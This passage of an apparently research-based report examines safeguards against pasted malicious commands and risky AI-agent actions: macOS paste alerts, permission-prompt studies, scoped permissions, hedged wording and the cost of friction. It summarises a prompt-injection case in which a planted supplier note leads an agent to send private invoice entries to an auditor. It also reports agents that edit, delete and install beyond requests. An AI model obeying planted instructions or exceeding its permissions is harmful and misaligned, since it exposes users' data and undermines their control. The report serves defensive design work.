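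### The separate block for known malware

Another protection in macOS 26.4 does examine how a command behaves. When someone pastes text into any terminal program, XProtect, the Mac's built-in malware defence, follows the programs that the command starts. It checks the internet addresses they use against a list of malicious sites and looks for behaviour typical of malware. If it finds a match, it stops the command and shows the message "Malware Detected, Paste Blocked". Apple's support page describes no "Paste Anyway" choice for this warning, only a way to report a website listed by mistake.

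*No Paste for You!* (Wardle, 2026) examines how macOS notifies XProtect of a paste. macOS sends XProtect the text and identifies the source and destination apps, then completes the paste only if XProtect permits it. Apple doesn't let other companies' security tools receive this information. BlockBlock detects the keyboard shortcut instead, so it misses text pasted from a menu.

*ClickFix-Angriff über Reddit* (Chris, 2026) reports a case in which this protection worked. A fake HBO Max advertisement on Reddit led Mac users to a page with a malicious command, and macOS blocked the command.

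| | Alert for occasional users | Block for known malware |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | The person and the source of the text | Internet addresses and behaviour |
| Whom it covers | People who seldom use Terminal | Anyone who pastes a command |
| Who decides | The user | macOS |
| False alarms | Probably most alerts | Probably few |
| What it misses | Regular users and people who click through | New attacks and ordinary commands that do damage |

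Dr. Drang's command got past both checks. Nobody had reason to list the private server as malicious, and deleting a folder is a normal thing for a command to do.

Apple seems to be extending the approach of judging apps by their behaviour. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) describes an August XProtect update with rules that stop unauthorised apps from opening certain folders, such as those where browsers keep their data. The rules appear to need macOS 27, which older Macs with Intel processors can't run. Such rules could limit the damage even after someone clicks "Paste Anyway".

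### No evidence yet on infections

No published data seem to show that the alert has reduced infections. Apple could record how often people choose "Don't Paste", much as browser makers counted how often people clicked through their warnings, but it doesn't appear to have released such figures.

Criminals soon moved to other routes, according to Infosecurity Magazine and to Howard Oakley of The Eclectic Light Company.

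Attacks that rely on pasted commands also continued. The security company Moonlock (2026) still ranked them as the main way into Macs in its mid-year report. SC Media's *New macOS stealer uses social engineering and coercion* (2026) describes one program that reached at least 100 victims in 33 countries in about two months. If a victim refuses to enter a password, the program keeps closing essential apps for up to 83 hours. In *Macfinger ClickFix campaign*, Duncan (2026) found another campaign against Macs still active in September.

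These reports don't show that the alert has failed. The victims may not have seen it if they had an older version of macOS or had used Terminal recently, and nobody knows how many more victims there would have been without it. A useful study would compare Macs that had the alert with similar ones that did not, and count the infections and the harmless commands that people gave up on.

### Showing what an action leads to

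An AI agent runs commands without pasting them, so Apple's alert doesn't appear. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the permission prompt, which usually describes only the next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) explains how describing only that action can hide a problem that began several steps earlier.

In their example, a user asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. An attacker has planted instructions in one supplier's note, and these lead the agent to copy the individual invoice entries into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file's name isn't suspicious. The user has to know what is in the file to see the problem.

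The researchers designed a prompt that quotes the user's original restriction and names the exact file and recipient. A sentence above the buttons explains that the agent built the attachment from individual invoice entries and would send it to the auditor. Users can open the records that sentence is based on. The prompt doesn't label the action as forbidden, so users still have to compare it with their own instruction.

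Eighty unpaid volunteers tested four kinds of prompt, with 20 people using each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
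| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The consequence display made people more cautious and also better at telling harmless requests from unsafe ones. With it, they approved harmless requests about 62 percentage points more often than unsafe ones, compared with about 37 points with the short description.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log and the consequence display contained the same facts, and the difference between them is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the consequence display reduced unsafe approvals by about 8 points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 20 points to an increase of 4. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence display than with the log, but still took twice as long as with the short description.

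The volunteers had more reason to pay attention than most users do, because half of the requests were unsafe. Even so, people with the best prompt approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30, the same number as people with the log. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when unsafe requests are rare.

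The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In practice, software would have to work out the consequences. The researchers tested their software separately on 240 scripted cases, and it detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alerts on five of 120 harmless actions. If it missed a violation, the user might see a clear, confident summary that omits the important fact, and could trust it more than an ordinary prompt. The researchers recommend testing whether people notice summaries that are deliberately wrong.

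### Permissions with a stated scope

A better prompt still interrupts people, so many choose "always allow", which often permits every later use of a tool. *Options, Not Clicks*, from May 2026, tests ConLeash, a narrower version of "always allow". If an agent asks to search a folder of sales documents, the user can allow all future searches in that folder, and ConLeash prompts the user again if the agent tries to search the whole home directory. An ordinary "always allow" for the search tool would let the second search run without a prompt.

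Sixteen people each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with the usual choices of "allow", "deny" and "always allow". They chose an "always allow" with limits in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash, and one without limits in 13.3 percent of their decisions with the usual choices. ConLeash then let 41.9 percent of the agent's actions go ahead without a prompt because they fell within limits the person had already approved. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

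In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond what the person had asked for. In one, the person asked it only to look through a project's files and show the code, but it also edited and deleted files, downloaded something and installed a package. The paper doesn't report how often people approved actions like these when ConLeash asked about them, and asking does little to protect people who often approve requests by reflex. The experiment shows that people like scoped permissions and will use them, but not that these permissions lead people to make fewer harmful decisions.

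The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions of developers working with agents. ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond an earlier permission. Many of these may have been harmless, since an agent often has a good reason to open a second folder.

People could also write limits in ordinary language, and no later approval could override them. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 limits that participants wrote. One of the failures was "Don't touch my photos", which was too vague for the system to turn into a rule. A laptop owner might write a limit like this, and it would be safer for the software to ask which folders hold the photos than to let the owner think the photos were protected.

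Scoped permissions also leave a gap when an agent installs software. ConLeash checks what the agent asks to do, but not what a package's own script does. To limit the package too, the computer has to run it in a sandbox.

### Why rules written in advance blocked less

Another way to reduce prompts is to let people set rules before the agent starts. In Yan's August 2026 study, 35 of the 113 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. They then supervised the same simulated day as the people who approved every action individually.

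The people with rules blocked about 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the assigned tasks, while those who approved each action blocked about 60 percent. The adjusted difference was 20 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 32. Rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't clearly save time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

The counts don't support the explanation that people wrote careless rules. The table covers all 245 actions that went too far in the group with rules.

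| Rule that applied | Actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Only 15 of the 148 actions that went ahead did so because of an "allow" rule. People approved the other 133 when the agent asked. Most of their rules were "ask" rules, which left the decision until the action came up.

This still doesn't explain why people with rules did worse than people without them. People with rules approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent for people who reviewed each action individually. If "ask" only postponed a decision, the two groups should have approved similar shares.

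Part of that gap may be because the strictest people had chosen "never" and so didn't see some of the prompts they would have refused. But this can't be the main reason, because even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked automatically, 60 percent of all 245 actions went ahead, still far above 40 percent.

Yan's study can't identify the cause. People who have set rules may feel they have already dealt with the risk, or may take a prompt as a sign that the request has passed some check. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan first assigned participants at random but later recruited extra people for the rules-only group.

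Every action involving private information went beyond the assigned tasks, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks. Only ten of the 35 people chose "never". But people setting the rule couldn't know that none of these actions would be needed, and someone who doesn't want an agent reading messages today may want it to find an address in them tomorrow. "Ask" is a sensible choice when a rule covers a whole category, because it avoids committing to a bad answer, which helps explain why so many people chose it.

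People using ConLeash committed themselves more readily, perhaps because they had a real request in front of them and could limit the permission to one folder. Yan suggests two ideas for future systems but did not test them. After a user has approved several messages to the same person, for example, the system could offer a similarly narrow rule for that recipient only. For reversible actions, it could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or let the user undo the action afterwards.

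### A redesigned prompt for an unfamiliar package

These results suggest how to improve the prompt that the laptop owner sees when an agent tries to install a tool to check what is filling the disk. The version below uses an invented package.

| Part | What the owner reads |
|---|---|
| Request | You asked: "Find out what is filling my disk." The agent wants to install a program called example-disk-tool. |
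| Source | A publisher who joined 12 days ago released this program. The agent found its name on a web page. |
| Reach | It can see the names and sizes of your files. It can't open or change them, and it can't use the internet. |
| Undo | You can remove it at any time. If you lift these limits, you may not be able to undo what it does. |
| Safer alternative | Your Mac's storage settings also show what is taking up space, and you don't have to install anything. |
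| Buttons | Open storage settings / Install with these limits / Don't install |

The first two parts have the best support. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw the exact action, their own instruction and the history behind it. Plain language probably helps too, since Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans but very few individual commands. But the experiment covered email, documents and purchasing, not packages. It is unclear whether people would understand why a new publisher is a reason for caution, and every honest developer is also new at first.

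Software outside the agent should fill in these details. The package registry can supply the publisher's history, and a record of the agent's actions can show where the agent found the package's name. If the agent filled them in itself, a web page that had deceived the agent could also influence what the owner reads.

The evidence for the line about what a program can access is that people willingly use scoped permissions, but *Options, Not Clicks* doesn't show that this makes them refuse more harmful actions. A sandbox must also enforce the stated limits for the line to be true. Without a sandbox, an accurate prompt would have to warn that the program can read, change or send almost any file the owner can open. This warning would apply to so many ordinary packages that people would soon learn to ignore it.

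None of the experiments described here tested whether people decide better when they know that an action can be undone. This matters because many of the accidents that Zhong and colleagues collected involved permanent loss. But telling people that an action can be undone could also make them less careful. Removing a program doesn't recover a password it has already stolen, so the prompt should offer this reassurance only while the limits prevent such a theft.

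These experiments also didn't test the effect of offering a safer alternative. The closest evidence comes from browser warnings about malware, which gave people an easy way to turn back and kept most of them away from the site. We can't tell from those data how much of the effect came from that option. The line suggesting an alternative may still be the most useful one for this owner, because opening the storage settings requires no judgement about the package. If an agent often suggested unsuitable alternatives, people would quickly stop reading them.

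The prompt should appear only for packages that are new to the user, for the same reason that Apple shows its alert only to people who seldom use Terminal. A laptop owner might see the prompt a few times a year, but a programmer starting a new project could see it dozens of times in an afternoon and would probably need a different design. The prompt would also miss a familiar package that became malicious in a later update, unless the limits on the package stayed in place.

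A trial could show some people this prompt and others the ordinary one, with a few unsafe packages among many harmless ones. It would count how often each group refused each kind of package. Many people in either group would probably approve without reading. The sandbox would still protect them, so developers should build its limits before they refine the prompt's wording.

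## What the assistant itself can say

Alerts and permission prompts come from the software around an assistant, and people tend to treat them as obstacles to the answer they want to read. The wording of the answer itself could protect people without adding another screen if it led them to doubt weak answers and trust strong ones. This requires people to respond sensibly to the wording and the assistant to identify which of its answers are weak.

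### Expressing doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes a large test of wording that expresses doubt, in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong. One group saw plain answers. In two other groups, half of the answers opened with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The fourth group had no AI. People in all four groups could search the web.

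| | Correct, all questions | Correct, AI right | Correct, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure" on half | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| "There is uncertainty" on half | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person doubt raised people's accuracy by about nine points, almost entirely on questions where the AI was wrong. Impersonal doubt raised it less, and the overall gain could be due to chance. Even first-person doubt restored only a little less than half of the accuracy people lost when the AI gave wrong answers without expressing doubt.

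The researchers chose at random which answers would sound unsure, so the phrase didn't indicate whether an answer was right. It seems to have helped by leading people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34 percent of the questions where the AI sounded unsure, compared with 23 percent of the others. An assistant that sounded unsure only when it had reason to might do better, since half of the answers that sounded unsure here were correct.

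First-person expressions of doubt also made people less keen to use the system. On a five-point scale, their wish to use it averaged 2.91 with these expressions and 3.25 with plain answers. One participant found it too "non-committal" to trust.

Small differences in phrasing can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people would rely on an answer 4 percent of the time if it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 percent if it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 percent if it began "I am certain it's". A neutral opening, "I would answer it's", also got 68 percent, so people seem to treat an answer without any hedge as fairly confident. The figures are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the gap between 4 and 96 percent is too large to be due to chance.

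### Whether the assistant knows when to sound unsure

Users normally don't see the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible answers as it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's estimates of whether the model was right, in experiments with 301 people. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

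The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about their reliability, but little of it reached readers. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 percent of the time. People who had read the model's ordinary explanation rated the right one more likely to be correct only about 59 or 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

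The researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. People were more confident in long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) than in short ones (34 words), and least confident in a bare sentence of about nine words. But the long explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong. They scored about 54 percent on that measure with long explanations and 57 percent with the bare sentence.

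Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model itself rated as doubtful. People's estimates were much more accurate in those cases. The researchers selected these cases afterwards and did not test an assistant that chose its words this way. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because few of them knew the subject. When they replaced the model's answer with another, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions. Similarly, a laptop owner who learns that a command is doubtful still doesn't have a better one.

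Newer models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports on models that rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, with an average of 98.5, but only 83 percent were right. That is 21 errors, when its ratings implied about two. Claude Fable 5's ratings varied more. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), newer models were not always better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated and tended to be underconfident, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst.

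Those tests used numbers, but most answers express uncertainty in words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was very consistent in the phrases it chose for likelihood. However, every model tested, including GPT-5.4, used the same few moderate phrases for uncertainty, however uncertain the data were. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that seven models that reason at length before answering also failed to express their own uncertainty faithfully in words. Instructions meant to fix this in other models did not carry over to these seven.

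An interface can also display uncertainty directly, but more detail isn't necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Some people saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others a score for each step of the reasoning, and others shading on individual words.

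Shading on words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer links, as if the scores made checking unnecessary. No version reliably improved accuracy. The shading result is hard to reconcile with that of Bo and colleagues, whose participants followed wrong advice less often when colours marked the improbable words. Perhaps an answer looks checked when most of its words have little or no shading, but neither experiment tested that.

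### Links help more than explanations

Assistants usually add reasons to their answers, and sometimes links, and the two have different effects. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with the help of a fictional assistant. The assistant was right half of the time.

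| The answer came with | Right answer followed | Wrong answer followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people follow the assistant more whether it was right or wrong. Links made them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what a countermeasure should do. (People followed bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

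Links without an explanation protected people best against wrong answers. But the figures in the table imply that people would get more questions right with both links and an explanation than with links alone, unless the assistant were right less than about 57 percent of the time. With an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time, they would score about 77 percent with both and 71 percent with links alone. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate assistant the same way. It also counts every error equally, which is wrong for a command that can erase a disk.

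Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so part of that difference may come from other differences between the two groups. The links also led to real and mostly accurate pages, whereas a link to a poor page could make a wrong answer look better supported.

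People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, at 69.7 percent compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent. Three of the twelve wrong explanations were contradictory. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could look for contradictions and highlight them.

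Records of ordinary use suggest that assistants seldom give people a source they can check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of conversations. Among answers that made a checkable claim, 31.9 percent appealed to an authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33 percent contained a written-out web address. The true share with links was probably higher, because the collections don't preserve every source that users saw.

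In 71 percent of these exchanges, the user's next message didn't question the answer. This doesn't prove that users believed it, since they may have checked it elsewhere. When an answer expressed uncertainty, people were more likely both to ask for support and to dispute it, with a slight lean towards asking that was clearer on technical questions. People who express a doubt this way usually raise it with the same assistant, which may repeat its mistake.

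Blanchard and colleagues also conclude that the more dependable effects come from features that make checking cheaper, as links do.

### A friendly tone and a button for checking

People may trust a chatbot more just because it is pleasant to talk to. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people asked what they thought was a new AI health assistant a question. Every reply was wrong, and one claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the replies more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

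The researchers also varied the means of checking. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the reply. In one version they could choose whether to press it, and in another they had to press it before going on. A last group had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so.

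Checking a reply with a button takes one click, which is much less effort than a web search. But every reply in the experiment was false, so a button that made people distrust everything would have looked just as good. People who chose to press it may also have been more doubtful already. And a real assistant would need a checker more reliable than itself, which is harder to build for an installation command than for a claim about ginger.

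Making an assistant sound less certain may matter less than making it sound less friendly. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 pieces of medical advice from a chatbot, some confident and some tentative. Tone made little difference, and people generally found the chatbot confident either way. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. The study is exploratory and provides weaker evidence than the experiment with "I'm not sure", which recorded people's actual answers. In this study, accuracy, tone and disclaimers did not vary independently, everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, and people reported only what they thought they would do.

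### Pointing to a problem or giving the answer

An assistant can also draw attention to a decision without making it. In an article for the business schools INSEAD and Wharton, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. Of these players, 36 held master titles. In some games, an AI showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged that the moment was critical. In the rest, it gave no help.

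Showing players the move improved that move the most, but they did worse on the moves that followed, making more mistakes and taking longer to decide. The researchers attribute this to players putting in less effort and losing their train of thought. A flag alone improved the flagged move by less, but it also improved play afterwards. Players did better with either kind of help than with none.

The flag alone gave expert players more than 70 percent of the benefit of seeing the move, while weaker players got less. This is a problem for the laptop owner, a beginner at terminal commands. "Be careful with this step" helps someone who knows what to look for, but a beginner also needs to know what could go wrong and what to do about it. The AI's chess moves were nearly always right, so the experiment can't show whether flags protect people from bad advice. A flag does, however, avoid giving people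 a bad move to copy.

### How often models add cautions

Most counts of disclaimers in AI answers come from medicine. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 model to 0.97 percent for the 2025 models.

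The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose disclaimers were poorly targeted. It added them to 81 percent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 percent of those about the safety of medicines. Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6 to 1.05 percent for questions about medical images. The 1.05 looks wrong and may be a misplaced decimal point, because their separate figures for the four 2025 models average about 10 percent, mainly because Gemini 2.0 Flash still added many disclaimers.

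The researchers counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, so they excluded sentences such as "I suggest you consult your physician". Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97 percent of the 908 answers indicated that the person should consult a professional. The advice was more pressing in more urgent cases. Another AI model scored the answers, and its agreement with doctors was only moderate in places, but 97 percent is high enough that the broad finding would probably hold even if many answers were scored wrongly. Models seem to have dropped explicit disclaimers while still advising people to see a professional.

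Later counts of disclaimers vary too much to show a trend. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested models including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on questions about back pain, and found disclaimers in 82.8 percent of text answers but only 28 percent of answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found them in 97 percent of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues found them in no more than 12 percent of the same model's answers about mammograms. The prompts and model versions differed, and such details evidently matter a great deal. None of these studies counted how often an assistant adds a caution before giving a terminal command.

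### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave. The points below come from OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025 and Anthropic's constitution of January 2026.

- **Uncertainty:** OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is.
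- **Reliance:** OpenAI tells its models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on them. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to try to increase reliance, but accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for working code may have no wish to learn programming.
- **Risky steps:** OpenAI asks its models to point out side effects that users may not expect, and to get approval for significant ones first. Anthropic asks Claude to take special care with destructive actions, and considers the moment just before one the best time to pause for confirmation.

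Both companies also discourage needless caveats. OpenAI specifically discourages reminders that the model is an AI, one of the phrases Sharma and colleagues searched for. This may explain part of the fall they measured.

These are aims, and measured behavior doesn't always match them. When a model is 98.5 percent confident in answers that are right 83 percent of the time, its confidence doesn't help users judge when to be careful. Agents also sometimes act without asking, and Zhong and colleagues collected reports of files deleted this way. The rules on reliance are harder to compare with evidence, because relying on a chatbot emotionally is different from trusting an installation command it gives.

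### Two answers about a video converter

Suppose a Mac owner asks an assistant how to turn a video into an MP4 file, and the assistant recommends an invented program called Example Converter. It could reply like this, with a command underneath:

> Pasting the line below into Terminal installs Example Converter, a free and safe tool, in under a minute. You may need to enter your Mac password.

Or it could reply like this, with a link and the same command:

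> Example Converter can do this. You can download it from the developer's site, linked here. I found the link on the project's official page, but I haven't tested the program. You can also install it with the line below, which downloads an installer from the same site and runs it. **This step is risky** because once you enter your password, the installer can change almost anything on your Mac. I'd check that the web address in the line matches the developer's site before pasting it. If you only need a smaller copy of the video, QuickTime Player, which is already on your Mac, can export one.

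The link is probably the most useful part of the longer answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, opening a link took extra effort, and most people didn't do it. Here people use the link to get the program, so they see where it comes from without setting out to check. A browser download also gets macOS's quarantine mark, which a file fetched by a terminal command may lack.

A beginner can follow the caution by comparing two web addresses. This would reveal a command that points to an unrelated site, but not a fake site that the assistant had mistaken for the real one, because the two addresses would then match.

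The sentence about what the command does is riskier, because it is an explanation, and explanations make people follow wrong answers as well as right ones. If the assistant has misread the command, the owner may be worse off than with no description. The longer answer is also nearly four times the length of the short one, and length alone raises confidence.

A criminal could also write the careful version. The planted ChatGPT page in the Huntress case already included reassurances about what its command would do, and adding a paragraph about risk would have been easy. Careful wording is good evidence only when it comes from an assistant that has looked up the source. An assistant that can't search the web should say that it is giving the developer's address from memory. The studies described here didn't compare answers like these two, so it is unknown how many people would take the safer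 route.

### Caveats on every answer

One objection is that people would soon tire of an assistant that wrote like this about everything, and there is some evidence for it. Expressing doubt about half of its answers made people less keen to use the AI search engine, and attention to repeated warnings fades. Three of the four models that Reis and colleagues tested mostly gave explicit advice to see a professional, even for patients whose symptoms were not urgent. Someone who gets that advice about every rash may overlook it when a symptom is serious.

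If every answer has a caveat, people also can't use the caveats to decide which answers to check. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. If all 1,000 have caveats, an answer with a caveat is wrong 5 percent of the time, which is just the overall error rate. If the assistant instead puts caveats on 40 of the wrong answers and 95 of the right ones, the user sees only 135 caveats, and about 30 percent of those answers are wrong, which makes them well worth checking. However, the other 10 wrong answers become more dangerous, because people will reasonably take the missing caveat as a good sign.

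The hard part is choosing which answers to caveat. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, DeepSeek R1's disclaimers were almost unrelated to whether its answers about eye emergencies were potentially harmful. Caveats placed this way are as uninformative as caveats on every answer, and they still take up the reader's attention.

Software installation is easier to warn about than most topics, because the assistant doesn't have to know how likely it is to be wrong. The command often shows whether it will download a program, require an administrator password or delete files. An assistant could mark those steps even when it is confident, and answer questions about recipes and synonyms without a warning. Someone who rarely installs anything would then see the warning a few times a year. The assistant would still miss commands whose effects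 are hidden in another file, like the clean-up command that Wu, Chen and colleagues describe.

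## What friction costs and when it is worth paying

Even a check that appears only before installing software or deleting files takes time, and it will lead some people to give up on a safe command. Designers have to decide whether the check prevents enough harm to justify these drawbacks.

### A sum for one check

A user deciding whether to check one piece of advice can weigh the effort against the likely harm. A designer can do a similar sum for all the actions on which a check would appear. The check pays when:

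p × d × L > c

- **p** is the share of the checked actions that are harmful.
- **d** is the added share of harmful actions that the check stops, not counting those that something else would have stopped.
- **L** is the average loss from a harmful action.
- **c** is the cost of one check, in time and in good actions that people abandon because of it.

The dollar amounts in this example are invented. Suppose that one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, that a permission prompt stops 12 percent of the harmful ones, and that each harmful action that goes ahead costs $2,000. Each prompt then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.12 × $2,000, or $0.24. If it takes ten seconds to read and the user's time is worth $60 an hour, it costs about $0.17, so the net benefit is only about $0.07 per prompt.

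Now suppose the software can pick out the riskiest 2 percent of actions, and that these include 80 percent of the harmful ones. The share of checked actions that are harmful rises to 0.8 × 0.001 ÷ 0.02, or 4 percent. People who see fewer prompts may read them more carefully, so suppose they now stop 17 percent of the harmful actions they see.

| | Prompt for every action | Prompt for the riskiest 2% |
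|---|---|---|
| Prompts per 1,000 actions | 1,000 | 20 |
| Harmful share of checked actions | 0.1% | 4% |
| Harmful actions stopped, of those checked | 12% | 17% |
| Benefit per prompt | $0.24 | $13.60 |
| Time cost per prompt | $0.17 | $0.17 |
| Net gain per 1,000 actions | $73 | $269 |

The two catch rates are close to the professional testers' overall and early-session rates in Anthropic's experiment. Most of the improvement comes from prompting people less often. If people read the rarer prompts no more carefully and still caught only 12 percent, the net gain would be about $189.

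The improvement also depends on the software picking the right actions. If it picked a random 2 percent of all actions, each prompt would be worth only $0.34.

The time cost leaves out the harmless actions that people abandon when prompted. If prompting for every action makes the user give up one harmless action in 100, and each of those was worth $10, every prompt costs an average of $0.10 more. The total cost of $0.27 is then more than the $0.24 benefit, so the prompt is no longer worth using.

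A prompt is also worth much less when an automatic check has already screened the action. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode and the testers together blocked only about 0.6 percentage points more of the dangerous commands than auto mode alone. With that figure for d, a prompt on every action would be worth about one cent.

Some interruptions save time, however. Wang and colleagues cite research in which letting agents ask users to clarify a task improved the agents' success by up to 74 percent. An agent that asks which folder to clear, for example, may avoid wasting an hour as well as deleting the wrong folder.

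### The time precautions take

Long before AI assistants, Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are often being rational, because a precaution takes up everyone's time while an attack harms only its victims.

Herley gives the example of an attack that affects 1 percent of users a year, with each victim losing ten hours. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. A precaution that takes each user longer than that uses more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly. Herley also estimates that if people spent a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid fake sites, the time would be worth about 100 times all the losses from those sites.

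This is a strong argument against asking people to check everything, but a weaker one against a rare check on installing software. A laptop owner who pastes six commands a year and spends ten seconds on a warning each time loses one minute a year.

The losses are different too. Herley was writing largely about bank fraud, whose victims usually got their money back. US rules limited a customer's liability for many unauthorised transfers to $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days. Such protections can't restore deleted photographs, and they don't cover cryptocurrency stolen from a wallet on the owner's computer.

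Herley compared the cost of precautions with the losses people suffered. Some people were already taking precautions, so those losses may be lower than they would be if everyone stopped.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each check as separate, but all prompts draw on the same attention. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) argues that every false alarm or unnecessary prompt takes attention away from the other messages that need it. People who are used to dismissing ordinary notifications can also start dismissing security warnings that look similar. If habituation reduced the share of harmful actions that people stop from 12 percent to 5 percent, a prompt on every action would be worth $0.10, which is less than it would cost.

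An average loss can also obscure a rare catastrophe. Suppose that 99 harmful actions in 100 cost $100 each and the other costs $190,100. The average is still $2,000, but few households could absorb the largest loss. It can be reasonable to pay more than the average loss justifies to avoid ruin, which is why people buy insurance.

A company can also easily miss rare, large losses when it estimates the average loss. If it examined 50 incidents of this kind, it would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing none of the large losses. In that case, it would estimate the average loss at $100 and the value of a prompt on every action at about $0.01, when the prompt is actually worth $0.24.

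The formula also doesn't distinguish harm to the user from harm to other people. A program that copies the laptop owner's files may take a client's tax records or a friend's private messages. If only $500 of the $2,000 loss falls on the owner, a prompt on every action is worth $0.24 to everyone affected but only $0.06 to the owner, who has good reason to skip it.

### When people make good advice worse

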